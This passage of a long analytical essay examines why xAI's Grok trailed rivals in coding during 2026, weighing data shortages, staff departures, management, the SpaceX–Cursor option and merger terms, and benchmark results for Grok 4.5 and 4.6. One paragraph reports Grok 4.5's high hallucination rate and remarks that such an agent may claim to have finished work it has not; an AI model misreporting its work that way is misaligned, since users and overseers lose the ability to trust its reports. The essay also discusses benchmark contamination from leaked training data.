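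The explanation makes sense technically. Public code consists mostly of finished programs and includes few records of the steps that a coding agent needs to learn. Anthropic's and Cursor's customers produced such records every day, and the companies could use the ones that customers allowed them to. xAI had no coding agent of its own until May 2026, so it had far fewer records. Its hundreds of human experts could write good examples, but they covered subjects from finance to science, and only some would have been programmers.

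A shortage of data from users made good coding models harder for xAI to build, but it can't have made them impossible. Every company starts without this data, and Anthropic's models were already popular with programmers before Claude Code existed. A company can also generate its own data, which mostly takes computing power, and xAI had that. xAI had also reportedly trained on Claude's outputs for months. Still, it seems to have been slow to find substitutes for user data.

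An accident made the data problem slightly worse. An employee deleted critical training data, and xAI lost two to three weeks of work, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. The story is embarrassing and memorable, which may give it more weight than it deserves. The best estimate of Grok's general lag in March was seven months, or about 30 weeks. Even if the whole delay fell on the next release of Grok, the accident would account for at most a tenth of that lag. It is more useful as evidence of how xAI was run, because a well-run company keeps copies of critical data.

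### A pre-training team of fewer than five

The same summary in The Decoder also reports that xAI's pre-training team had shrunk to fewer than five people. Weak pre-training limits what later training can add. The company seems to have had trouble keeping a leader for the team. Kroiss led it until March, and a later leader, Juntang Zhuang, left too, according to Tokenfeed. Tokenfeed is a humorous AI news site and a weak source on its own, but it was relaying The Information. If Il Sole 24 Ore was right about Zhang's job, xAI lost three heads of pre-training in a few months.

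Fewer than five people is a very small pre-training team for a company trying to build one of the world's best models. Pre-training involves choosing and cleaning the data, designing the model, running small experiments to predict how a large one will behave, and watching the main run for weeks to fix problems. A team that small can keep a run going if the earlier work was good, but it will struggle to prepare the next one at the same time.

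However, the timing is wrong for this to explain the lag in the spring. The report about the team's size dates from June, and Kroiss, who had led the team, left only in March, when Grok had been behind in coding since at least January. Poor pre-training should also hurt a model in most subjects, but Grok's weakness was worst in coding. Long programming jobs depend heavily on post-training, so it seems more important that four leaders of Grok's coding work left within months, according to The Decoder's summary. A new leader needs time to learn what the last one tried and may then change direction, so four changes could easily have set Grok back more than the deleted data did.

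A headcount also shows a team's size at only one point in time. xAI could have moved people to pre-training from elsewhere, or given some of the work to engineers who weren't formally on the team.

### Did xAI keep Grok too small?

Another possible explanation is that xAI built a fairly small model so that it could afford to serve a mass audience. Larger models generally know more and handle difficult work better, but they cost more to run. Grok serves many of its users on X for free, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that will pay a high price for a model that finishes the job. xAI therefore has a reason to favour a cheap model, and programmers would be the first to notice its weaknesses.

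It's possible to check roughly whether cost forced xAI to do this. A model needs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter (each one it uses for a given token) to process one token. About 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in early 2026. Suppose that each of them accounts for 50,000 tokens a month and that the model has 100 billion active parameters. Both numbers are assumptions. The calculation then runs as follows:

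1. The users need 117 million × 50,000 tokens, or about 5.9 trillion tokens a month.
2. At 200 billion operations per token, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory. At 11% utilisation it does about 2.9 × 10²⁰ in a 30-day month.
4. xAI would therefore need about 4,100 chips.

A model ten times as large would need about 41,000 chips, or 8% of xAI's stock. The company would need more chips in reserve for busy hours, and the assumed number of tokens could be several times too low. Even so, xAI probably had enough chips to serve a much larger model.

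xAI could also have offered two models, a small one for casual questions and a large one for programmers. Subscribers paid $300 a month for early access to Grok Build, which would cover a good deal of computing. If Grok was too small for serious programming, xAI either chose not to offer a larger model or failed to train one, and the number of users is a weak excuse. The reported complaints inside xAI were about data, chip use and people, so model size is the most speculative of these explanations.

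### A late start

Musk's preferred excuse is xAI's youth, and it has some merit. The company had to hire staff, build data centres and develop training methods while its rivals were improving models they already had. It released the first Grok quickly, eight months after it was founded.

But a company's age is a poor predictor of its rank in AI. Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, yet Wildeford estimated in March that it was level with xAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in China in 2023, were only about two months behind xAI, despite American restrictions on the chips they could buy. If xAI's youth had been the main problem, its huge stock of chips should have put it further ahead of companies of the same age.

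xAI launched Grok Build three years and two months after its founding, while Anthropic took a little more than four years to make Claude Code generally available. Anthropic had to work out what such a product should look like, though, and xAI could study Claude Code. By 2025 it was clear that programmers would pay for these tools, and xAI could have made one its priority then. Its decision not to prioritize coding sooner probably explains the lag better than its later founding does.

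### Macrohard, companions and video

xAI did have many other things to work on. Coding was only one of the four areas in Musk's February reorganisation, as Bloomberg reported. The company was also running "companions", chatbot characters for users to talk to. Their engagement had fallen short of expectations and frustrated Musk, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cited.

Musk's later decisions suggest that he came to see some of this as a distraction and thought the main product needed more people. The company shut down the companions project in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, an attempt to build an AI office worker, to Grok's core abilities, Ehsan wrote. It made the cuts at Imagine two months later.

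Macrohard is a less clear case of distraction. It was meant to build agents that could do the work of a whole software company, and Nolan described it as a coding and agents project that competed with Codex and Claude Code, so progress on it should have helped Grok to code. xAI may have gone wrong by trying to replace entire companies before it had an agent that programmers wanted to use for small tasks such as fixing a bug. By mid-March Macrohard had lost its leader and was reportedly on pause, so xAI got little from it in time for the spring.

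Rivals also had side projects. Google makes video models, a search engine and phones, and OpenAI spread itself over many products. Anthropic was more focused and led in coding, which fits the idea that focus helps. But one company is a small sample, and OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic in coding by February.

Moving people between projects helps only if they have the right skills. An expert in video generation can learn to work on coding models, but it would take longer than a week, and they might not do the work as well as a new recruit who already knows the subject. The November cuts may have had more to do with Musk's rule about revenue per chip than with a shortage of staff elsewhere.

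### Management and burnout

Several reports blame the way Musk ran the company. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* attributes the past year's high turnover to extremely heavy workloads, a requirement to work in the office and lucrative offers from rivals. The Next Web wrote in March that insiders cited a mixture of burnout and Musk's management style, and that multiple people familiar with the situation said morale was poor. Nolan noted that xAI's general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering had all left within the year before February, so the turnover wasn't confined to people who build models.

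This style of management could also plausibly have made Grok worse. Musk set unrealistic deadlines for training, and staff cut corners on Grok to meet them, according to The Information's sources as relayed by Tokenfeed. A team in a hurry might not check its data or test whether its chips are running efficiently, and xAI's managers later complained about both faults. However, the account of the deadlines and cut corners is a second-hand report of what unnamed people said.

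Musk's defenders can point out that he runs SpaceX and Tesla in much the same way. Wayt's *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* describes him as an extremely demanding boss whose staff tend to leave when he focuses on a problem, either fired or miserable enough to quit. Yet SpaceX became the world's leading launch company under him. He also built xAI's data centres very quickly, and they were good enough for Anthropic to rent.

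The Next Web argued that this approach works in hardware but fails in research, where the best people have many other offers and little patience for instability. Meta had reportedly offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. Rocket engineers have few alternatives that compare with SpaceX, but a leading AI researcher can change employers within days. This seems right about why people left. The article also claimed that no amount of money can rebuild a research culture once its creators have gone. That goes too far, because Grok improved a great deal between March and August, after all of them had left.

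### Which way did the causation run?

Most of the founders' departures came too late to explain why Grok was behind in early 2026. A large model takes months to prepare and train, so Grok's quality at that point depended mostly on work from 2025, and eight of the eleven founders were still at xAI when that year ended. Two earlier departures could have hurt. Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left in August 2025, and the loss of Kosic in 2024 may have contributed to xAI's later poor use of its chips. But there's no direct evidence that either departure had these effects, and xAI hired many other engineers in the meantime.

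There is better evidence that the lag caused some of the departures. Zhang is the clearest case, because he reportedly told colleagues that he was leaving after Musk blamed him for the coding product. eWeek reported that Musk's complaints about poor performance at a staff meeting led both Zhang and Dai to resign. Ba reportedly left in February amid tensions over demands to improve the models. Wayt, who had reported on Musk's dissatisfaction with xAI's progress the week before Wu and Ba left, connected it to their departures. The March dismissals followed from an audit that Musk ordered because he was unhappy with coding.

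It is unclear whether Wu left because of Grok's lag in coding, despite the timing. In January he told staff that losing Claude would push xAI to develop its own coding models, and he left about a month later. He may have been tired of the pressure to catch up, but the company had also just merged with SpaceX, and governments were investigating Grok over sexualised images of real people, so he had other possible reasons to leave. Yang gave his health as the reason for his departure, and a few exits among eleven ambitious people over three years would be normal at any company.

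The departures may have prolonged the lag. xAI missed Musk's coding deadlines for April, May and June while it was changing its coding leaders, losing its pre-training staff and putting satellite engineers in charge. These changes very likely caused some delay. Each missed deadline also gave Musk another reason to replace people, so the lag and the turnover may have made each other worse.

The delay caused by the departures is harder to estimate. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, about three months after the last founder left, and the stronger Grok 4.6 followed by mid-August. The people who left may not have been essential, or may even have hindered the work. Or they may have already done much of the work on these models, in which case the damage would show up only in later versions. Both explanations are harder to judge because Cursor began helping in April, which could have hidden any harm from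 the departures.

The timing also can't rule out a common cause for the lag and the departures. Suppose impossible deadlines led staff to neglect the training data and also wore them out. Grok would fall behind first, because bad data affects the next model, and people would leave a few months later. Events did happen in that order, but they would have done so too if the lag alone had driven people away. If it did, a better Grok should make people stay, but if the deadlines caused both problems, xAI will keep losing people even when its models are good.

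xAI lost eight founders in three months. OpenAI had lost most of its own founders by the end of 2024 and remained one of the leaders, but they left over about nine years, so it had time to train their successors.

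## Was the coding lag the reason for the Cursor deal?

Grok's coding lag was probably the main reason SpaceX turned to Cursor in April 2026. It explains the purchase less well, because SpaceX already had a contract for Cursor's help with Grok before it decided to buy the company. Buying was also made more attractive by Cursor's customers, its engineers, the high price of SpaceX's own shares, and the $10 billion SpaceX would have owed if it hadn't bought Cursor.

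### From two hires to a merger

In March, the month Musk admitted that xAI was behind in coding, he recruited Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor to SpaceX. They couldn't bring Cursor's records of how developers used its editor. About five months later, SpaceX owned the company.

SpaceX signed two contracts with Cursor on 19 April and announced them on X on 21 April. It wrote that the companies were working together on "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", and that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. According to *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook, the 72-word post left open whether the agreement was binding. SpaceX disclosed many of the missing terms on 1 June in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus.

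Under the first contract, the compute agreement, SpaceX gave Cursor time on its chips. In exchange, Cursor had to contribute staff, data, prompts, code and technical know-how. The two companies would improve existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones. Both would own any joint model, and either could sell it without sharing the proceeds.

The second contract gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor but did not require it to. It also put Cursor under "certain exclusivity obligations", which normally stop a company from negotiating a sale to anyone else.

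SpaceX quickly used its right to buy Cursor. Under the terms in the June prospectus, it could buy during a 30-day window opening seven trading days after it completed its share offering, or on 30 September if that came first. SpaceX listed on 12 June, so the window should have opened around 24 June. But The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reported that it signed a binding merger agreement on 16 June, so the two companies had presumably agreed to bring the date forward. Two weeks earlier, SpaceX had written that its checks on Cursor's business and technology were still preliminary.

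The merger took effect on 14 August and made Cursor's maker, Anysphere, a wholly owned subsidiary, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

### How the option worked

A call option is a right to buy something at a price set in advance. The holder can wait to learn more about what it is worth before deciding. Usually the holder pays for this right at the start. SpaceX's option was unusual because the company would pay for the right only if it decided not to buy.

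Reports disagree about whether that $10 billion bill was payment for joint work or a breakup fee, which a buyer pays for abandoning a deal. SpaceX's prospectus splits it into a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". SpaceX would owe both if it ended the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had seriously broken its terms. *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) therefore accurately describes the money as "breakup and service fees".

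Legally, 85% of the $10 billion was for services. But SpaceX would owe that part only if the purchase fell through, so the full $10 billion affected the decision as a breakup fee would. If Cursor is worth *V* billion dollars to SpaceX, buying it yields a net gain of *V* − 60 billion and walking away loses 10 billion, so buying is better whenever *V* is above 50.

| Cursor's worth to SpaceX | Result of buying | Result of walking away | Better choice |
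|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | gain of $20 billion | loss of $10 billion | Buy |
| $55 billion | loss of $5 billion | loss of $10 billion | Buy |
| $30 billion | loss of $30 billion | loss of $10 billion | Walk away |

Granda noted that in April Cursor was reportedly already in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. If that was a fair price, SpaceX had little reason to walk away unless Cursor lost value.

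Granda expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if Cursor managed to train a coding model on xAI's chips that could rival Codex and Claude Code. The arithmetic suggests that SpaceX might have bought it even after a mediocre result. SpaceX signed the merger three weeks before it released Grok 4.5, so if the joint work did persuade it, the evidence came from models that were still unreleased.

The option still had advantages over buying Cursor in April. The two companies could start work at once, and SpaceX could put off paying until its shares had a market price. Granda also thought the timing would let SpaceX keep Cursor's details out of its prospectus. The prospectus does describe the contracts at length and lists $3.1 billion of Cursor assets in January, including $2.7 billion in cash, but its passages on the deal don't give Cursor's revenue or profit.

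### What the $60 billion was worth

SpaceX paid entirely in shares. The contract set their total value at $60 billion, and the number of shares was that amount divided by SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before the closing, with more weight on days of heavy trading (Quartz, 2026).

A high share price therefore made Cursor cheaper for SpaceX's existing owners. At the reported listing price of $135, SpaceX would have had to issue about 444 million shares. At the mid-June price, it needed only about 312 million, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists about 13.6 billion shares in October. On that count, the higher price cut the stake going to Cursor's owners from 3.3% of SpaceX to 2.3%. Stan (2026) made the same argument in *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper* the day after the merger agreement.

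The price was about double the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025. Whether SpaceX overpaid depends partly on which revenue figure one uses. The price was 30 times Cursor's annual revenue by Granda's April figure of $2 billion, but 15 times by Fortune's June figure of $4 billion. The $2.6 billion that others reported may cover only business customers.

The answer also depends on what SpaceX's shares were really worth. Morningstar's *SpaceX* put their fair value at $62 each, when the market price was about $192. If Morningstar was right, $60 billion of shares at the market price were really worth about $19 billion (60 × 62 ÷ 192). The fee for walking away was $10 billion in cash, so buying Cursor would have cost only about $9 billion more. A buyer who privately agreed with Morningstar would therefore have bought Cursor even if it was worth only $10 billion.

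There is no evidence that Musk agreed. But a company whose shares are expensive has a reason to buy other companies with them, however good its AI models are. Tully worried about this and called the shares potentially "vastly overvalued".

The price SpaceX records in its accounts can also differ a good deal from $60 billion. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reports that some Cursor employees who owned shares signed "Revest Agreements" before the merger. Under such agreements, people usually lose some of the shares they already own if they leave early. American accounting rules treat shares that people must earn through future work as pay, not as part of the price of the company.

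If a third of the $60 billion went to employees on such terms, SpaceX would record a purchase price of about $40 billion and charge the other $20 billion as staff costs over the following years. The two amounts might not add up to exactly $60 billion, because accountants value the shares at their price on the closing day, whereas the contract used a seven-day average. Any new awards to keep employees would also add to the total.

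### What Cursor wanted

Cursor explained the deal as a way to get more computing power. In an April blog post, it wrote that a shortage had limited the training of its models, according to Analytics Insight's *SpaceX Gains Option to Buy AI Startup Cursor for $60 Billion*. When the purchase closed, Cursor wrote that SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

Cursor couldn't easily have bought this capacity itself. Its $2.7 billion in cash would have covered about two months of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX. Cursor didn't need that much capacity, but Anthropic was one of its competitors.

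Anthropic was also one of Cursor's suppliers, which gave Cursor a reason to want better models of its own. Cursor sold access to Claude and to OpenAI's models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sold Claude Code and Codex to the same developers. Either supplier could raise its prices or withdraw its models, as Anthropic had largely done to Windsurf in 2025. This motive is an inference, since Cursor hasn't given it as its reason for the deal, but it fits Cursor's behaviour. Cursor launched its own coding model, Composer, in 2025, followed by Composer 2, which SpaceX says offered better coding at lower cost. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* quotes Hargreaves Lansdown analyst Matt Britzman calling Cursor's models "very impressive" relative to their cost. But Cursor would have needed to train much more expensive models to replace Claude for the hardest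 jobs.

The April contracts were good for Cursor however they turned out, and Granda called Cursor the clear winner. If SpaceX walked away, Cursor would collect almost four times the cash it had held in January and keep its rights in any joint models.

The merger was more of a gamble. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, told employees it was "a big risk, or a big bet", according to *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Granda had warned in April that SpaceX would probably push Cursor towards Grok and risk alienating developers who valued Cursor's choice of models. Cursor still offers that choice, but two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI threatened to withdraw. The merger also left Cursor dependent on a single owner instead of several suppliers.

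### Did SpaceX buy Cursor to catch up?

The order of events in March and April supports this explanation. Musk admitted the lag, hired two people from Cursor, and then made a deal with the whole company. Two days before signing, he wrote that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do".

Journalists also described the deal this way from the start. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) called it part of SpaceX's efforts to catch up with rivals in AI coding tools, and The Next Web wrote in June that the purchase was meant to help Grok catch up. These descriptions add little to the evidence from the timing because they are the reporters' words, not SpaceX's.

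Granda went further and called the deal a "clear admission" that xAI was significantly behind the other leading labs. If xAI's models were competitive, Granda argued, SpaceX wouldn't need to pay an outside team $10 billion or more to train coding models on SpaceX's computers. This is a good argument about the compute agreement, under which Cursor's staff would help improve Grok, but a weaker one about the purchase. OpenAI had strong models when it tried to buy Windsurf in 2025, so a company can want a popular code editor without being far behind.

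SpaceX never wrote in its passages on Cursor that Grok was behind. The same prospectus presents Grok as a "frontier model". What it did put in writing was a set of expected benefits, which match some of the suggested motives better than others. (The word "inference" in these quotations means running a finished model for its users.)

| Possible motive | What SpaceX wrote about Cursor | What outsiders have to deduce |
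|---|---|---|
| Better models | It expected to "accelerate the development of our existing AI models, including Grok" | That Grok needed help because it lagged in coding |
| Usage data | Access would "enhance our model training and inference, including with respect to Grok" | How badly xAI lacked such data |
| Customers | Cursor could expand the distribution of SpaceX's AI | That SpaceX wanted Cursor's revenue |
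| Engineers | SpaceX expected to retain "certain Cursor talent" | That they would replace people xAI had lost |
| Work for xAI's chips | Coding drives "sustained inference demand" | That SpaceX was short of uses for its chips |
| A story for the share listing | Nothing | The whole motive |

SpaceX probably did expect these benefits, since investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But a prospectus is also a sales document, and any company would rather describe a purchase as speeding up its progress than as a rescue. The contract terms are better evidence because they show what SpaceX bargained for. It gave up time on valuable chips in return for people, data and know-how, which xAI's coding effort was short of. It's hard to see why it would have accepted that trade in April if Grok had already been as good as Claude at programming. Benzinga wrote that the full rationale would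 remain unclear until the terms of the compute agreement came out, apparently unaware that SpaceX had summarised them on 1 June.

Musk's first address to Cursor's staff, in August, also fits this explanation. The Information, citing five people, reported that he told the staff the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. Five sources is a good number for a private meeting, and the chief executive of a listed company has little to gain from saying this. He was speaking after the purchase, though, to new employees he wanted to motivate. The remark confirms that he thought xAI was behind in August, four months after he signed the option, but it doesn't establish that he bought Cursor for that reason.

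### A story for the stock market

SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported that it disclosed the option in the same week that it opened a three-day roadshow for Wall Street analysts to defend a $1.75 trillion valuation. The disclosure came in April, the month after Musk admitted the lag, but also in the week when SpaceX most needed a good story about AI. We therefore can't tell from the timing alone how much the lag or the share sale motivated the deal.

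Cursor suited that story well. SpaceX told investors that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion a year, of which $22.7 trillion would come from AI applications for businesses. xAI had few business customers to support such a claim, but according to Fortune, 67% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor's tools.

But this motive explains the option better than the purchase. By 16 June SpaceX had listed and sold its shares. It could have let the window open, waited until late July and then paid the $10 billion to walk away. That would have been embarrassing as well as expensive, but a company that cared only about the story wouldn't have hurried to complete the deal.

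Some investors objected to the deal. Granda thought that xAI and Cursor distracted from a promising rocket and satellite business, and Tully called the likely dilution a red flag for shareholders. But SpaceX's shares rose about 5% in premarket trading on the day it announced the merger, according to the stock-data site Quiver Quantitative.

### Customers and revenue

Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in under two years, and its business sales tripled in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reported. That growth was an obvious attraction for a company that had struggled to sell Grok to businesses.

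Yet SpaceX played down Cursor's revenue in its prospectus. It wrote that Cursor "has historically earned some revenue" from customers, and warned that sales after a purchase might differ significantly from past levels. Prospectuses are written cautiously, but this is still an odd way to describe one of the fastest-growing software businesses in the world if its sales are the reason for buying it.

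Cursor's revenue is also small beside SpaceX's other AI income. The company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, with help from computing leases, Grok and Cursor, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX owned Cursor for only 48 days of that quarter, so at $4 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed about $530 million, or 7% of the total. Anthropic's lease alone was worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the original rate, and SpaceX didn't have to issue any shares to get it.

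Cursor's customers may have mattered more as potential users of Grok. Few programmers had tried Grok Build, but in Cursor, SpaceX could offer Grok to more than a million people a day, in the same menu as Claude. That would help with the lag in adoption even if it didn't improve the model, but only if Grok became good enough for people to pick it.

### Data and engineers

Access to Cursor's data is the best-documented motive for the deal, and it is closely tied to the coding lag. Musk's auditors had reportedly blamed poor training data for xAI's slow progress in coding. Cursor's tools were producing 150 million lines of code a day for businesses, according to Fortune, and Cursor could see which suggestions developers kept, changed or rejected.

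But SpaceX didn't have to buy Cursor to get its data, because the compute agreement already required Cursor to contribute some. The purchase made this access permanent. It also stopped Cursor from selling a jointly owned model in competition with Grok, which the partnership would have allowed. And it permanently kept other buyers from acquiring Cursor, while the exclusivity in the option agreement would have expired.

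Under the compute agreement, Cursor also lent some of its engineers to SpaceX, and the purchase, with its Revest Agreements, gave them a strong reason to stay. SpaceX had gaps to fill after the departures from xAI. Morningstar expected the acquisition to speed up Grok's improvement partly by bringing in a team quickly. Hiring the same people one at a time would have been slower, and many would have given up valuable Cursor shares by leaving.

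### Work for idle chips

In the spring, xAI was using its chips so poorly that it could have lent some to Cursor with little effect on its own work. This is a plausible motive for the April agreement. Granda read the deal as a bet that Cursor's models needed more computing power.

By June, SpaceX no longer needed to buy a company to keep its chips in use, which made that explanation for the Cursor deal much less plausible. Anthropic's lease, signed in May, covered about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,850 per chip. Although SpaceX wrote that it had enough capacity for its own models as well as its customers, 10,000 chips lent to Cursor for a month could have earned it about $38 million from a tenant like Anthropic.

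## Has Grok caught up in coding?

Grok nearly caught up in coding in August and September 2026 but has since fallen behind again. Between July and September, xAI released three models trained with Cursor's help, each better than the last. The newest, Grok 4.7, roughly matched the leading models on one coding test but trailed on others. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, while xAI has released nothing newer. On 1 December, Grok 4.7 ranked eighth of the twelve models on Cursor's own leaderboard, and it had lost its cost advantage.

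### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's data

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. In an earlier X post, preserved by Backlist, Musk had written that a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, and that its supplementary training included "a lot of Cursor data". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* puts the amount at trillions of tokens. xAI had been short of this kind of data, which records how developers and coding agents work on real projects.

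The two companies then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than another. The companies therefore needed problems that even the best models fail. Engineers described each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested each problem's software environment. Cursor wrote that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

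Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). At 60,000 input and 3,000 output tokens, the bug repair in the online shop would cost about 14 cents with Grok and 38 cents with Opus.

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", but faster and cheaper. That was roughly fair. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported that Grok 4.5 trailed Opus 4.8 by four and a half points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. But Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, scored 70% on DeepSWE 1.1, which measures how many real issues from GitHub projects a model can resolve, while Grok 4.5 scored 53%. Musk said that Fable was "definitely better".

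Broader rankings were similar. Grok 4.5 came ninth overall on the leaderboard that Electrek cited, with 76.3 points, and its coding score of 68.6 was the lowest on the board. Last place is less serious among leading models, but it shows that coding was still a weak area for Grok, despite all the data from Cursor. On LiveBench, another set of tests, Grok only just reached the top tier, level with open Chinese models that cost far less.

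Handy AI also reported that Grok 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 54% on one test, up from 25% for the previous Grok. An agent that invents an answer instead of checking the code will waste steps or, worse, report that it has finished when it hasn't. The developer Osmani was more positive, writing that the model had "earned a real slot" for fast, cheap work where mistakes matter less, and that his remaining doubts were about safety and openness. His verdict fits Musk's argument that most tasks don't need the best model.

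### The leaked codebase

Cursor tests coding agents with its internal benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark's tasks are ambiguous, come from real Cursor sessions and each involve several files. In a footnote to the launch post, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage on this test because the model's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase.

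If such a snapshot was taken after a bug was fixed, it gives the model the answer. In the shop example, it would include the corrected line for the page count. A snapshot from before the fix still shows where things are in the codebase and what they do, so the model spends less effort searching and makes fewer wrong guesses.

Cursor said it didn't know how much the leak had raised the score. Some arithmetic gives an idea of the range. Suppose a share *c* of the tasks benefits from the leak, and the model scores *q* on those and *p* on the rest. Its overall score is then

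(1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*

Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on Cursor's July leaderboard. If the leak helped on a tenth of the tasks and Grok solved 90% of those, it scored about 64% on the rest, so the leak added less than three points. If the leak helped on three tenths, at the same solve rate, Grok scored about 57% on the rest and the leak added ten points. Without those ten points, Grok 4.5 would have been about level with Composer 2.5, Cursor's older and much cheaper model, which scored 56.1%.

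Cursor handled the leak fairly well. It left the score out of its launch comparison, marked it with an asterisk on the leaderboard, and said it had removed the data for future models. Five weeks later, xAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 listed the old model's 66.7% without any warning. This hardly helped xAI, because the inflated score made the new model's improvement look smaller.

### Grok 4.6 and a lead of 0.3 points

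xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. The new model had a longer supplementary training run than Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). xAI also used Grok 4.5 to write new example solutions for it and filtered out the faulty ones. This is distillation with xAI's own model as the teacher, so it broke nobody's terms.

At launch, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2, just below Fable 5's 70.5%. Nine days later, Musk announced that Grok had taken first place. With a setting that allowed longer reasoning, it scored 70.8% and cost an average of $2.81 per task, compared with $17.32 for Fable 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

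Those averages include the tasks that the models failed. Dividing the cost per task by the share solved gives the cost of each success:

- Grok 4.6 cost $2.81 ÷ 0.708, or $3.97 per solved task.
- GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.69 ÷ 0.672, or $8.47.
- Claude Opus 5 cost $8.23 ÷ 0.700, or $11.76.
- Claude Fable 5 cost $17.32 ÷ 0.705, or $24.57.

Grok therefore cost about a sixth as much as Fable 5 per solved task. This comparison somewhat overstates Grok's advantage because it uses each rival's most expensive setting. Fable 5 scored 66.5% on a lower setting at about half the price, and Opus 5 scored 66.7% at $3.91 per task, or $5.86 per solved task. Grok was still cheaper than either, which is much more impressive than its lead in the score.

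The 0.3-point lead is weak evidence that Grok was better at coding. If the test had 500 tasks, the lead would amount to one or two of them. Chance could easily produce a five-point gap between two equally good models on a test of that size. If the two models' errors were independent, it would take about 180,000 tasks to show reliably that a 0.3-point gap was real. Because the models attempted the same tasks, fewer would be needed, but probably still tens of thousands. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

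SpaceX also owned the test by the time Musk announced the result. Cursor could have favoured Grok when it chose the tasks or the grading rules, although there is no sign that it did. A more likely problem is that Grok had trained on data from Cursor's users, and the tasks came from Cursor's users too. Even if no answers leaked, that training would raise Grok's score on this test more than it would help programmers who use other editors.

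CursorBench 4.0, the next version of Cursor's test, allows a rough check of whether the two models Cursor had helped to train, Grok 4.6 and Composer 2.5, had an advantage on the old tasks. It introduced new, longer problems, and every model's score fell. At their best settings, Opus 5 lost 23 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 26, while Composer 2.5 lost 28 and Grok 4.6 lost 29. On Cursor's October leaderboard, Grok 4.6 fell from just ahead of Opus 5 to five points behind it. The two models Cursor had helped to train lost the most, as one would expect if they had an advantage before, but Grok's weakness at long tasks could explain its fall just as well. In August, it scored 26% on another test, Terminal-Bench 3.0, against about 34% for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

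### What outsiders found

The most useful independent test of Grok 4.6 comes from Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source project that makes a popular framework for building websites. The project ran each model three times on each of 21 programming tasks, at its maker's default setting.

Ruby on Rails reported in August that Grok 4.6 completed 52 of its 63 runs, or 83%, for a total of $49. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and newer Fable 5.1 each completed 58 runs, or 92%, and Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, reached 90%. Grok completed six fewer runs than either Anthropic model, and two tasks that it failed every time could account for that gap. Still, Grok was also close to OpenAI's model and a little behind Anthropic's in most other results from that month.

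Grok's cost advantage was much smaller on this test. Fable 5 cost $2.56 per completed run and Grok cost 94 cents, so Fable 5 was less than three times as expensive, not six times. Anthropic then narrowed the gap further with Fable 5.1, which the project tested by early September. The new model cost $1.29 per completed run and succeeded more often than Grok.

In August, Cognition, an AI startup that makes coding agents, similarly ranked Grok 4.6 above GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly below Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

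xAI's launch table left out Opus 5, which made Grok look closer to the top. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, Grok 4.6 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 62. i-SCOOP's *Grok 4.6 agents are built for work that takes hours* adds that Opus 5 led with 63. But two points is still a small gap, and on the same organisation's index of agent work, Grok 4.6 tied with Opus 5 for first place.

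Grok had its best month in August, but The Information reported that Musk told Cursor's staff that same month that Grok was falling behind. He may have cared less about the August scores than about how fast his rivals were improving. If so, he was right to worry, because Grok did fall behind in the autumn.

### Grok 4.7 and the long jobs

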